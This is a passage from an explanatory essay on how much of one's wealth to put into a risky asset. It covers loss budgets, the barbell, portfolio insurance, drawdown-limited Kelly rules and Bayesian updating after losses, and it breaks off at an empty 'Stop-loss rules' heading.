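The estimate (wins + ½)/(rounds + 1) is what a Bayesian would calculate after starting with a prior that chances near 0 or 1 are more likely than chances near one half. The bettor does not have to believe in that prior to benefit from the guarantee, which holds even against an opponent who knows her rule and picks the flips to hurt her. The rule is Cover and Ordentlich's improved universal portfolio, applied to a coin.

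Orabona and Pál also allow outcomes anywhere between −1 and 1, and an investor can use this version if she is willing to set a limit on how far the asset could move in a year. Suppose she sets it at 60% in either direction and divides each year's excess return by 60%. The running example's returns then average 0.1, and the rule stakes 25 × 0.1/26, or 9.6% of her wealth. She would lose that stake if the asset fell 60%, so her exposure is 0.096/0.6 = 0.16. With a limit of 100%, her exposure is 0.06.

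These exposures are small because the rule in effect divides the mean by the square of the largest possible move, whereas the Kelly bet divides it by the variance. She is preparing for a market that could move by 60% every year. If the market moves by more than that, the guarantee no longer applies.

The probability theorists Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory, game-theoretic probability, on games like this. They test a claim about the odds by asking how much money someone could make by betting against it, without ever risking more than her starting stake. If the even-money odds were fair, no strategy would have more than a 1 in 19 chance of ever multiplying her money by 19. The gambler who turned $25 into $480 multiplied the starting stake by more than 19, which is good evidence that the odds were not fair. An investor can test any forecast that offers definite odds this way,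 but she can't work out how much to stake next from the result alone.

### Loss budgets

Other rules ignore past returns and start from the loss the investor can stand. If she divides the largest loss she will tolerate by the largest fall she thinks the asset could suffer, she gets her exposure:

exposure = tolerable loss/worst fall

An investor who will accept a loss of 20% and fears a crash of 60% holds 0.33 of her wealth in the asset. If she fears a fall of 70%, like the disaster that was missing from the 25-year record, she holds 0.29. If she thinks the asset could become worthless, she holds 0.2. In the running example, with a true mean of 6%, an exposure of 0.33 adds 1.8% of growth a year and an exposure of 0.2 adds 1.1%, compared with 4.5% for the Kelly bet.

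The expected return does not appear in the formula. She would get the same 0.33 for an asset with a mean excess return of 2% or −2%, so a loss budget can only set an upper limit on the position. She still needs a reason to think the asset will beat cash.

She can lose more than she planned if the asset falls further than she guessed. At an exposure of 0.33, an 80% fall costs her 27% of her wealth. She also loses more, 36% in total, if she tops the asset back up to 0.33 after a 60% fall and a second 60% fall follows. Only an investor who budgets for a total loss and never adds to the asset can be sure of keeping 80% of her starting wealth, and even she can lose more than 20% of her wealth after it has grown. If the asset triples while cash stands still, her exposure rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and a total loss of the asset would then cost her 43% of her wealth. To protect those gains, she would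 need a floor that rises with her wealth.

A loss budget involves no probabilities, but one can work out which crash probability would have led to the same exposure. *Leverage and Uncertainty* gives an approximate Kelly bet for an asset with a rare large loss of known size and frequency. In the running example, with a possible 60% fall added to the ordinary fluctuations, this bet is about one third when the fall has a 6% chance each year, which matches the exposure from a 20% loss budget. An investor who thinks such crashes come once in 50 years is therefore being very cautious with that budget, at least if growth is her aim. One who expects them every ten years should hold none of the asset, because its mean excess return would be negative.

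### The barbell

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, favours a version of the loss budget that traders call a barbell. The investor keeps most of her money in the safest assets she can find and puts the rest into very risky ones. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) points out that someone with 80% of her portfolio in safe assets cannot lose more than 20%, whatever model of returns is right.

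The running example gives an exposure of 0.2 under this rule, but a barbell investor would probably want something wilder for the risky part, such as options that usually expire worthless and occasionally pay many times their price. Whether that is a good idea depends on the price of the options, which the barbell rule does not take into account. The 20% limit on losses also applies only once. If she refills the risky part to 20% every year and loses all of it three times, she is down 49%. Geman and colleagues also do not count changes in the value of the safe asset as risk, but government bonds have at times lost most of their value to inflation.

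The paper's main argument is more ambitious. Banks and funds often work under limits on large losses, while knowing little about the rest of the distribution. Geman and colleagues take such limits as given and then assume as little as possible about everything else, by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Their limits fix three numbers for the whole portfolio:

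- the chance of a return below some level;
- the average return when that happens;
- the overall mean.

Suppose an investor accepts a 5% chance of losing more than 20% in a year, an average loss of 30% in those years, and a mean return of 6%. Her other years must then average a gain of 7.9%. The highest-entropy distribution that meets these constraints has two exponential pieces that meet at −20%, a short one below and a long one above. Under this distribution, she has a 0.7% chance of losing more than 40%, a 46% chance of making any gain, and a 7.7% chance of gaining more than 50%. As the average loss in the bad years shrinks towards 20%, the lower piece becomes a spike at −20%. Her loss is then capped at 20% and her gains are spread as widely as possible, which is the barbell.

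This calculation still relies on assumptions. An investor who doesn't know the distribution may have no basis for the 5%, the 30% or the 6%. She can't leave out the mean either. Geman and colleagues show that with limits on losses alone, no distribution has the highest entropy, because the gains can always be spread over a wider range. The calculation also doesn't produce an exposure, since it assumes she has already arranged her holdings to satisfy the limits. High entropy describes her ignorance, but the argument doesn't show that she should want returns to be as unpredictable as possible.

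A result about the bell curve is more useful for choosing a size. Under a bell curve, the first two numbers fix both the mean and the volatility, so an investor cannot choose her loss limits and her expected return separately. If she allows a 5% chance of losing more than 20%, her mean return can be positive only if the losses beyond 20% average more than 25%. In the running example, an exposure of 0.74 gives that 5% chance, with an average loss of 26% in the years when she loses more than 20%. The hard budget of 0.2 is much lower because it does not assume a bell curve.

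### Investments whose outcomes nobody can list

All the methods so far require the investor either to name the asset's worst fall or to watch its returns and adjust. In an essay first published in 2006, Zeckhauser discusses investments that allow neither, such as a company with an untried technology or a building project in a place where nobody has built before. His advice is mostly about which of these to accept. He looks for investments that most people cannot make because they lack some skill or connection, and in which the seller is unlikely to know more than the buyer.

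The second condition matters more than most people realise. In an experiment he describes, a seller knows what an asset is worth to her, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. It is worth 50% more to the buyer, who makes a single offer without knowing the value. Buyers typically offer $50 or $60, but every positive offer loses money on average. For example, a seller accepts $60 only if the asset is worth less than that to her, so the assets sold at this price are worth an average of $30 to her and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average.

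Zeckhauser advises people without special skills to invest alongside someone who has them, on the same terms, which he calls a sidecar investment. He put money into Tengion, a company that hoped to grow replacement organs from patients' own cells, because he trusted its president and experienced venture capital firms were investing on the same basis. In January 2006 he also proposed investing in Gazprom, the Russian gas company, on the grounds that well-connected Russians were buying it. The price rose from about $34 to more than $60 by the spring of 2008 and then collapsed. Whether an investor made or lost a lot of money depended on when she sold, and the Russian insiders would not have told her when to sell.

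Zeckhauser explains the Kelly bet and Samuelson's objection to it, then says that he cannot solve the problem of how much to invest. He points out that the models usually leave out what matters most, which is that the investor's money may be locked up for an unknown number of years, so she cannot reduce a position after a loss. Selling early is expensive. A share in a property partnership with only a few years left typically sells for about 30% less than its expected value, and an investment sold at that discount must have gained 43% to break even.

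Dubach, in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, quotes him as advising investors to risk a larger percentage of their capital when their advantage is larger. Dubach concludes that they should concentrate on a few investments where they have a large advantage, as Warren Buffett does, instead of spreading money evenly. The maxim is sound, but it only ranks investments. An investor cannot tell from it whether her best idea deserves 2% of her wealth or 40%, and people who overestimate their advantage will put too much money into investments they have misjudged.

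Zeckhauser does offer one rough picture of the odds. If prices move symmetrically in percentage terms, an investment is as likely to return ten times the money as to shrink to a tenth. The Kelly bet on such a gamble is exactly half of wealth, and it stays at half for any other multiple and its reciprocal. This gives a second justification for the equal split, for an investor who has no more reason to expect the asset to beat cash than to trail it. But he grants that nothing forces returns to be symmetric, and the size of the bet is sensitive to that assumption. If the investment could also become worthless, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the Kelly bet falls to about 28% of wealth.

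A loss budget is a safer guide to the total, since any of these investments can become worthless and she may be unable to sell before it does. If she can tolerate losing 20% of her wealth, she could put 2% into each of ten investments. If nine fail and one returns ten times her money, she gets the whole budget back. Zeckhauser also expects some failures, and thinks an investor whose unknowable investments never look foolish afterwards is too cautious. She can take that attitude only if she has not borrowed to make the investments and does not need the money before they pay out.

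## Rules that cut risk as losses near a limit

A loss budget doesn't protect an investor's later gains. To protect them too, she can set a floor at, for example, 80% of the highest wealth she has reached, so the floor rises with each new peak. Her cushion is her current wealth minus the floor. Under the cushion rule, she holds a fixed multiple of the cushion in the risky asset, so she sells as losses bring her closer to the floor.

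### From portfolio insurance to a drawdown limit

The first rules of this kind had a floor that did not depend on the investor's gains. Mancinelli (2022), in *Managing cash-in risk within Portfolio Insurance strategies*, traces them to Mark Rubinstein and Hayne Leland, who proposed portfolio insurance in 1976 after pension funds had left a falling stock market and missed its recovery. Early versions copied the payoff of an option, which took a complicated formula and a fixed end date. In 1986 and 1987 André Perold, and separately Fischer Black and Robert Jones, advocated a simpler method called constant-proportion portfolio insurance:

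amount in shares = multiple × (wealth − floor)

In *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, Perold and Sharpe (1995, first published in 1988) give the example of an investor with $100, a floor of $75 and a multiple of 2. Her cushion above the floor is $25, so she holds twice that, $50, in shares. If the market falls 10%, her shares are worth $45 and her wealth is $95. Her cushion is now $20, so she sells $5 of shares to reduce her holding to $40. If the market rises instead, her cushion grows and she buys more shares.

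The same formula covers two simpler strategies. With a multiple of 1 and a floor equal to the money in cash, the investor never needs to trade, as with the equal split between cash and the asset. With a floor of zero, the multiple is a constant exposure.

In Perold and Black's version, the floor grows only at the interest rate on cash, so after a long rise in the market it lies far below the investor's wealth and protects little of it. Tony Estep and Mark Kritzman suggested in 1988 that the floor should also rise with the portfolio's highest value. Grossman and Zhou (1993) gave such a floor a theoretical basis in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*. They showed that investors with constant relative risk aversion who refuse to lose more than a fixed percentage of their peak wealth should hold an amount of the risky asset proportional to the cushion, which is their wealth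 minus the floor.

Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the result in 1994. In 2012, Kardaras, Obłój and Platen proved a version that holds for almost any pattern of returns, provided that prices move without jumps (*The numéraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments*).

### The Kelly bet applied to the cushion

For an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth within the limit, the right multiple is the Kelly bet. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) writes her exposure as

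exposure = Kelly bet × (1 − floor/wealth)

In the running example, the Kelly bet is 1.5. The table applies the rule to an investor whose wealth peaked at $100 and who will accept a drawdown of at most 20%.

| Drawdown | Wealth | Cushion | Amount in the asset | Exposure | Average years to regain the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $20 | $30.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5% | $95 | $15 | $22.50 | 0.24 | 6 |
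| 10% | $90 | $10 | $15.00 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 15% | $85 | $5 | $7.50 | 0.09 | 31 |
| 19% | $81 | $1 | $1.50 | 0.02 | 67 |

*Wealth and its peak are measured relative to cash, so the floor rises with interest*

The portfolio can be treated as two accounts. The first holds the floor, $80, in cash. The second holds the cushion and invests it at an exposure of 1.5, as a full Kelly investor would. While total wealth is below its peak, the floor doesn't change, so the second account has the same percentage gains and losses as a full Kelly portfolio. A 10% drawdown in total wealth halves the second account.

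At a new peak, each dollar gained raises the floor by 80 cents. The cushion is then a fifth of her wealth, so a 1% gain in the second account raises the total by only 0.2%. Lasting growth can come only from new peaks, so her wealth grows at one fifth of the full Kelly rate, or 0.9% a year above cash instead of 4.5%. Over 25 years, $100 grows to about $125 relative to cash, compared with about $308 at the full Kelly rate. Kardaras and colleagues prove that no strategy that always stays within the limit can grow faster in the long run.

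A portfolio with a constant exposure of 0.16 would also grow by 0.9% a year. It would eventually break the 20% limit but spend only about 2% of the time beyond it, and its average drawdown would be about 5%. The average drawdown under the cushion rule is 10%, because in the long run the investor spends as much time near the floor as near the peak. She gets an absolute limit in exchange for larger drawdowns most of the time. The cushion rule suits someone for whom crossing the limit would be a disaster, such as a fund manager whose clients would withdraw their money.

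A seemingly simpler rule is to hold the full Kelly bet and sell everything at a drawdown of 20%, after which the investor must stay in cash for good. Kardaras and colleagues find that no strategy beats this one up to the moment of sale, by their measure of expected relative return. But in the running example, a portfolio with an exposure of 1.5 has its first 20% drawdown after an average of only seven months.

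The cushion rule limits the loss from a bad estimate of the mean but doesn't correct the estimate. If the true mean is 3%, a multiple of 1.5 is double the right one, and the investor's wealth grows no faster than cash. If the true mean is zero, a full Kelly investor falls behind cash by 4.5% a year indefinitely, while the cushion investor loses at most 20% of her peak wealth. She should still reduce the multiple to allow for estimation error, as with any Kelly bet. With a multiple of 0.75, she invests 0.15 of her wealth at the peak, and her wealth grows by 0.7% a year if the mean is 6%, or by 0.2% if it is 3%.

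### A limit that needs no probabilities

The guarantee so far depends on continuous trading and prices that never jump. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, replaces both assumptions with a bound on how bad the return can be between trades. The investor lists the returns she considers possible, without giving them probabilities. Her drawdown stays within the limit for every sequence of those returns if and only if, in each period, the worst possible loss plus trading costs is no larger than the cushion.

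The proof is short. If the next period takes her to a new peak, she has no drawdown. Otherwise the floor does not move, and she stays above it if she loses no more than the cushion. If some possible return would lose her more than the cushion, she breaks the limit whenever that return comes next.

As a share of wealth, the cushion is

(limit − drawdown)/(1 − drawdown)

and dividing this by the worst percentage loss on the asset gives the most she can hold. Suppose she trades once a year and believes the asset cannot lose more than 30% in a year. With a 20% limit, she can hold up to 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 of her wealth at the peak. After a 10% drawdown, the cushion is 11% of her wealth and the most she can hold is 0.37. This is the loss budget from before, recalculated each year with the cushion as the budget. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*,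 had already characterised the investments that guarantee a drawdown limit, and the newer theorem adds trading costs and worst losses that change over time.

These figures are upper limits, and holding that much would usually be a mistake. An exposure of 0.67 at the peak is 3.33 times the cushion. That is more than double the Kelly bet, so by the continuous formula the investor's long-run growth would be no better than that of cash. A single 30% fall would use up the whole cushion, whereas with a multiple of 1.5 it would use up 45% of it. The sensible multiple is the smaller of the Kelly bet after shrinkage and 1 divided by the worst loss.

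An investor with a constant exposure can also guarantee a drawdown limit over a fixed number of years, but only by assuming the worst return in every period. To survive 25 losses of 30% in a row without a drawdown above 20%, she could hold only 3% of her wealth in the asset. Hsieh proves that if returns are independent from one period to the next, the best cushion-based policy has an expected return at least as high as any constant exposure with the same guarantee. In simulations with an American share fund and a Treasury bond fund, the policy's expected return was higher at every drawdown limit tested above zero, over horizons of one month to one year.

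The comparison has two weaknesses. It ranks policies by average final wealth, which favours large bets. Its simulations also draw from the same 2,910 daily returns, from 2015 to 2026, that define the worst loss, so they never produce a fall that the investor has not allowed for.

### Limiting the chance of a loss instead

An investor who knows the odds can accept a small chance of falling below the limit and hold more of the risky asset. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) look for the bets that grow wealth fastest while keeping the chance of it ever falling below a given level under a chosen probability. They measure the fall from starting wealth, which protects less than a limit on drawdowns from the peak.

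The exact problem is hard to solve, so they replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can handle easily. Let R be the factor by which one round of bets multiplies wealth. If the gambler wants less than a probability β of falling below a fraction α of her starting wealth, she requires that

average of R^(−λ) ≤ 1, where λ = log β/log α

For a 10% chance of losing 30%, λ is log(0.1)/log(0.7), or 6.46. The condition works because it keeps the average of wealth^(−λ) from rising as the rounds go on. If wealth starts at 1, this quantity also starts at 1, and it reaches 10 if wealth falls to 0.7. A positive quantity whose average never rises above 1 has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10. In the same way, a gambler betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 19 chance of multiplying her money by 19. The condition also limits the chance of other losses. For example, the chance of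 losing half is at most 0.5^6.46, or 1.1%.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on two simulated sets of 19 risky bets plus cash. The table gives the growth rate per round and the chance that wealth falls more than 30% below the starting sum within 100 rounds.

| Bets | First set, growth | First set, chance of the loss | Second set, growth | Second set, chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
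| Full Kelly | 6.2% | 40% | 7.7% | 57% |
| Guaranteed chance below 10% | 4.3% | 7% | 3.9% | 8% |
| Condition relaxed until the chance is about 10% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.3% | 10% |

With fractional Kelly at the same 10% risk, wealth grew by about 3.5% a round in the first set, compared with 4.7% for the new method. In the second set, the two did about equally well. The full Kelly bets in the first set were concentrated on one gamble. Fractional Kelly shrinks every bet by the same proportion, while the new method also spreads the money across other gambles.

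With one risky asset, the method gives a fraction of the Kelly bet. In the running example, an investor who accepts a 10% chance of ever falling 20% below her starting wealth, relative to cash, can keep a constant 0.27 of her wealth in the risky asset. Her wealth then grows about 1.4% a year faster than cash, compared with 0.9% under the cushion rule.

But the 10% depends on the estimated mean being right. If the true mean is 3%, the chance of the loss is 35%, and if it is zero, the loss is certain eventually. The condition also requires the full distribution of returns, which an investor with 25 years of data doesn't know. Hsieh's theorem requires only the worst return, which is also hard to know, but a mistake about the mean cannot push losses past Hsieh's limit.

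### Price gaps and slow trading

The portfolio can fall below its floor if the investor underestimates the worst possible loss. Perold and Sharpe note that the floor is safe as long as the market falls by no more than 1 divided by the multiple before the investor can trade. That limit is 67% for a multiple of 1.5 and 30% for a multiple of 3.33. *Gap risk* is the risk of a larger fall, and *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) defines the gap as the amount by which the portfolio ends below its guaranteed value.

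Gaps come from trading too rarely or from sudden jumps in price. Mancinelli gives a formula for the risk from rare trading when returns follow a bell curve. In the running example, an investor with a multiple of 3.33 who trades once a year has a 2.4% chance of breaking the floor each year, and a 45% chance over 25 years. If she trades monthly, the chance is practically zero. With a multiple of 1.5, even yearly trading is enough.

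Trading more often does not protect against a jump, such as the sudden 70% fall missing from the 25-year record. In such a fall, an investor whose wealth is at its peak loses 21% of it with a multiple of 1.5, one percentage point more than her limit, and 47% with a multiple of 3.33. A low multiple makes a loss beyond the limit both less likely and smaller.

*Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) concludes that raising the volatility in a model without jumps does not solve the problem of pricing or hedging losses from gaps. The paper starts with an asset that moves continuously and has the same 20% volatility as the running example. Adding downward jumps that average 10% and arrive about once a decade, along with smaller upward jumps, completely changes the losses from gaps.

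An investor could instead buy an option that pays out when a gap occurs, as the finance researcher Peter Tankov proposed in 2010, or lower the multiple when markets become more dangerous. The option costs money and protects the investor only if its seller can still pay after a crash. Lowering the multiple helps only if the danger is visible beforehand.

Frequent adjustment raises trading costs. In the running example, if the investor's $30 holding falls 10% when her wealth is at its $100 peak, the holding is worth $27, her wealth is $97 and her cushion is $17. She should then hold $25.50, so she sells $1.50, half of the change in the holding's value. If she adjusts daily, she trades about 1.3 times the value of her holding each year, compared with 0.3 times if she adjusts monthly. With a multiple of 3.33, she trades nearly six times its value each year if she adjusts daily.

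She also loses when prices reverse, even if trading is free. In Perold and Sharpe's example with a floor of $75, suppose the market falls from 100 to 90 and then returns to 100. The investor ends with $99.44 because she sold $5 of shares at the low. Someone who restores a 60% exposure after each move buys at the low and ends with $100.27.

The rule can also lose its long-run growth advantage when trading happens only at intervals, as *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) shows. With yearly trading, the multiple of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable approximation, but it hasn't been proven to be the best choice.

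### Many investors selling together

Every investor who sells after a fall needs someone else to buy. Perold and Sharpe argue that if more investors adopt portfolio insurance, falling markets will have too few buyers and rising markets too few sellers, so prices will swing more widely. Investors who buy after falls may then earn high returns. Of the strategies they compare, only buying and holding could work for everyone at once.

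American institutions were using portfolio insurance on a large scale in October 1987, when the Dow Jones fell 23% in a day. Their selling added to the fall, although economists disagree about how much. An insured investor who could not trade during the fall would have ended up below her floor if her multiple was above about 4.3. With a multiple of 1.5, she would have lost about a third of her cushion.

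The worst loss therefore depends partly on how many other investors follow similar rules. An investor who estimates it from a period when such rules were rare may set it too low, and she has no simple way to find out how much money in the market is now managed under them.

A floor tied to peak wealth can also cause selling in rising markets. If the asset gains 1% when the investor in the running example is at her $100 peak, her holding rises to $30.30. But the floor rises to $80.24, so she should hold only $30.09, and she sells 21 cents' worth. Grossman and Zhou conjecture that if enough investors behaved like this, the market would meet resistance as it approached a record high.

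### Stuck in cash

Portfolio insurance can shut investors out of a recovery, although it was supposed to keep them in the market for one. Once a sudden price drop has used up the cushion (the portfolio's value above the floor), the investor holds only cash. If the floor grows at the cash rate, the cushion never returns, and Mancinelli points out that the investor can neither recover her losses nor share in a later rise.

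She is almost as badly off when a little of the cushion remains. At a drawdown of 19%, her cushion must grow twentyfold before she regains her peak relative to cash. This is why the average recovery in the running example takes 67 years, even if the true mean is 6%.

A limit stated in dollars is less likely to leave an investor stuck in cash if cash pays interest. If her floor is $80 and she has exactly $80 in cash at 3%, after a year she has $82.40, which gives her a cushion of $2.40 and room to hold $3.60 of the asset. Interest alone would return her to $100 in about seven and a half years. However, a dollar limit protects her less than a limit measured against cash, because it allows her to fall further behind what cash would have earned. When interest rates are close to zero, the two limits are nearly the same, and she can again get stuck in cash under either one.

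Hsieh (2023) observes in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* that as losses near the limit, the rule acts like an order to sell everything and may miss profitable opportunities afterwards. Hsieh proposes restarting the rule, and reports that the restarted version could do better in tests on past prices of a share fund and cryptocurrency, even after trading costs.

An investor who restarts after losing 20%, treating what is left as her new peak, accepts the risk of another 20% loss, which could leave her 36% below the old peak. Perold and Sharpe show that if she keeps resetting the floor in proportion to her current wealth, her exposure becomes a constant share of that wealth and she no longer has a drawdown limit. For example, if the floor is always 80% of her current wealth, her cushion is always 20%, and a multiple of 1.5 keeps her exposure at 30% of her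 wealth.

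## Whether to cut risk sharply after losses

An investor who has set a floor on her wealth sells after a loss because her cushion above the floor has shrunk. An investor who has no floor and knows the odds should keep the same share of her wealth in the asset, because the Kelly bet depends only on the mean and variance of future returns, and a past loss changes neither. Without a floor, a sharp cut makes sense only if the loss has changed the investor's view of the odds, or if someone else could force her to sell later on worse terms.

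### Trading to keep the exposure constant

Keeping the exposure constant still involves trading. Suppose three investors each have $100,000 and the asset falls 20%.

| Exposure | Holding before the fall | Holding after it | Wealth after it | Holding that restores the exposure | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | Buys $5,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | None |
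| 1.5 | $150,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $105,000 | Sells $15,000 |

The investor at 0.5 buys because her cash kept its value, so the asset now makes up only 44% of her wealth. The investor at 1.5 still owes $50,000, so her exposure has risen to 1.71 and she sells. She has to sell after every fall, even if she is as confident in the asset as ever.

Resetting the exposure helps when prices reverse, as in Perold and Sharpe's example, but hurts when they trend. After two consecutive 20% falls, an investor who resets to 0.5 each time has $81,000, compared with $82,000 for one who leaves her holdings alone. Rattray, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic Rebalancing*, warn that markets often trend during crises, when mechanical rebalancing can lead to much larger drawdowns than buying and holding. One remedy they propose is to put some money into a trend-following strategy, which tends to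 gain in such markets.

### What an investor can learn from a loss

An investor who has estimated the odds should treat a loss as new data. In the running example, even a 26th year with an excess return of −20% calls for only a small cut in exposure. It lowers the average from 6% to (25 × 6% − 20%)/26 = 5%, and the estimated Kelly bet from 1.5 to 1.25. A Bayesian Kelly investor whose prior is centred on zero with a spread of 4% would reduce her exposure from 0.75 to 0.64.

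She may also suspect that the asset has stopped beating cash. Suppose she gave this a 5% chance before the loss. At a volatility of 20%, a return of −20% is 1.3 standard deviations below a mean of 6%, and 1 below a mean of zero. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the loss is exp((1.3² − 1²)/2) = 1.41 times as likely if the mean excess return is now zero. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the asset has stopped beating cash rises from 5% to only 7%.

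Now suppose she holds a strategy that she believes earns 10% a year above cash with a volatility of 5%, though she sees a 5% chance that its edge has gone and its mean is zero. It then loses 5% in a year. That is 3 standard deviations below a mean of 10%, which should happen about once in 740 years, but only 1 below a mean of zero. The loss is exp((3² − 1²)/2) = 55 times as likely if the edge has gone, so the probability she gives to that rises from 5% to 74%. Her expected return drops from 9.5% to 2.6%, so she should cut her exposure by nearly three quarters.

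The difference comes from the Sharpe ratio, which is 0.3 for the asset and 2 for the strategy. Steady good returns are easier to tell apart from no returns. The table shows what it would take to raise a 5% suspicion to 50%.

| Sharpe ratio | Loss in a single year, as a multiple of volatility | Typical wait if the edge has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 65 years |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 24 years |
| 1 | 2.4 | 6 years |
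| 2 | 0.5 | 18 months |

In the running example, a single-year loss would have to reach 193% to justify abandoning the asset on these grounds, which is impossible. In most cases, a bad decade would not justify it either.

A short record makes a large adjustment more reasonable. If the investor had only five years of returns averaging 6%, a 20% loss in the sixth year would lower the average to 1.7% and the estimated Kelly bet from 1.5 to 0.42. With the same prior as before, her exposure would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. The Krichevsky–Trofimov betting rule cut the stake so sharply after a single loss, from two thirds to a quarter, because the record contained only three flips.

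The 74% depends on the investor's initial suspicion and the strategy's volatility, neither of which she can know precisely. If her initial suspicion was 1% instead of 5%, the loss raises it to 36%. If volatility had risen to 10% that year, the loss would be much less surprising under either mean, and a 5% suspicion would rise to only 13%. But higher volatility is also a reason to hold less if she expects it to last, since doubling the volatility divides the Kelly bet by four.

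### Normal and abnormal drawdowns

Investors usually track drawdowns rather than calendar-year returns. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how deep or long a drawdown must be before a manager should doubt a strategy's Sharpe ratio. They assume that returns follow a bell curve and look at the drawdown in progress at the end of ten years. There is a 5% chance that it is deeper than about 1.5 times the yearly volatility divided by the Sharpe ratio, and a 5% chance that it has lasted longer than about 2.14 years divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio.

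For the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a volatility of 5%, these limits are a depth of 3.75% and a length of about six months. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that the drawdown has lasted seven years or more. For the running example, the formula gives 24 years, which is longer than the ten-year period the example covers, so the length of a drawdown is almost useless as a warning there.

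If a drawdown passes the limit, Rej and colleagues see three possible explanations. The manager was unlucky, she overestimated the Sharpe ratio, or returns don't follow a bell curve. They would lower the Sharpe ratio until the observed drawdown again has a 5% probability. For a strategy with a 5% drawdown, this means lowering the ratio from 2 to 1.5. The adjustment is cautious only in that it finds the highest Sharpe ratio still compatible with the drawdown, and it ignores how plausible a lost edge was beforehand.

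The limit also applies to a single date chosen in advance, whereas a worried manager checks the portfolio every day. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulates the worst drawdown at any time over periods of up to five years.

| Sharpe ratio | Worst in 2 years, typical | Worst in 2 years, one case in ten | Worst in 5 years, typical | Worst in 5 years, one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
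| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.40 |

*Drawdowns as multiples of yearly volatility*

For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, the typical worst drawdown over two years is 0.75 times the volatility. On any given date, a drawdown that deep should occur only 5% of the time. A manager who sold the first time her strategy fell that far would therefore have about an even chance of selling on a false alarm within two years. At a volatility of 5%, a drawdown of 5% at some point in two years is quite ordinary, although a loss of 5% over a calendar year is extremely rare.

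*Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) studies limits that apply over longer periods. According to LeCompte's summary in *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric*, they simulated 100,000 histories of monthly returns for each set of assumptions. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a volatility of 10% and a horizon of ten years, 43% of the histories had a drawdown of at least 20%, and 9.9% had one of at least 30%. When they used actual American share returns since 1926, the 43% rose to 55%, because real returns have fat tails and volatile months tend to cluster.

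A drawdown limit is a useful warning only if strategies without an edge reach it more often than strategies with one. By an approximate calculation, about 84% of strategies with no excess return would have a 20% drawdown within ten years, and about half would have a 30% drawdown. The same calculation reproduces the 43% and 9.9% figures for strategies with an edge. A 20% drawdown therefore only doubles the odds that the edge is missing, raising a 5% probability to about 9%. A 30% drawdown multiplies the odds by five, raising the same 5% to about 21%. The 30% limit gives better evidence, but about half of the strategies without an edge would not reach it in ten years.

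Van Hemert and colleagues also considered a rule that halves the allocation when the drawdown passes a threshold and restores it once the portfolio recovers half the loss. LeCompte reports that they find such rules reasonable for an investor who believes that strategies become less effective over time, for example because competitors copy them. They recommend increasing the drawdown threshold over time, since even a good strategy will eventually have a bad drawdown. They warn that the rule usually lowers the overall expected return unless the investor takes more risk elsewhere.

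### Buying more as the price falls

An investor who ignores what a loss might reveal can end up worse off than one who overreacts. A puzzle by Todd Proebsting, which Thorp discussed in 2008, shows how. Suppose a share costs $10 and will turn out to be worth either $30 or nothing, with equal probability. Buying it is a bet that pays 2 to 1, and the Kelly bet is 25% of wealth, so an investor with $100 buys $25 worth.

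The price then halves to $5, but she still believes the odds are even. The bet now pays 5 to 1, for which the Kelly bet is 40% of her wealth. Her shares have fallen to $12.50 and her wealth to $87.50, so she should hold $35 and buys another $22.50 worth. She has now put in $47.50 in total, $7.50 more than if she had waited and bought all her shares at the lower price.

The investor's possible loss keeps growing as the offers improve. If they pay 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1 and so on, she commits a quarter of her remaining cash each time. After ten offers, she has staked 94% of her original wealth on a single event that has a 50% chance of ruining her.

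The problem lies in the usual calculation, which assumes that the terms on offer will stay the same until the bet pays out, and not in the Kelly bet itself. An investor who knew that the price had a 50% chance of halving to $5 before the outcome would buy nothing at $10. In practice, she cannot list all the prices that might come next, so each purchase looks right when she makes it.

She also assumes that a falling price contains no information, but other people may know something she does not. A price of $10 is fair if the share has a one in three chance of paying out, and $5 is fair if the chance is one in six. If the fall lowers her own estimate from one half to one third, the Kelly bet is 20% of her remaining wealth, and she buys only $5 more. If her estimate drops below about 29%, she should sell.

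An investor who buys more of a share as its price falls can limit her losses by capping the total money she puts in, but not by capping the value of her position. If she caps the position at $10,000 and tops it up to that amount whenever the price halves, she loses $5,000 at each halving, and this can happen any number of times.

Buying after a fall is most dangerous with a single company or a concentrated bet, because the fall often reflects bad news that is hard to see from outside. The investor at 0.5 who bought after a 20% fall was in a better position if her asset was a broad share fund, because such a fund is less likely to become worthless and 25 years of returns outweigh one bad year.

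### Stop-loss rules

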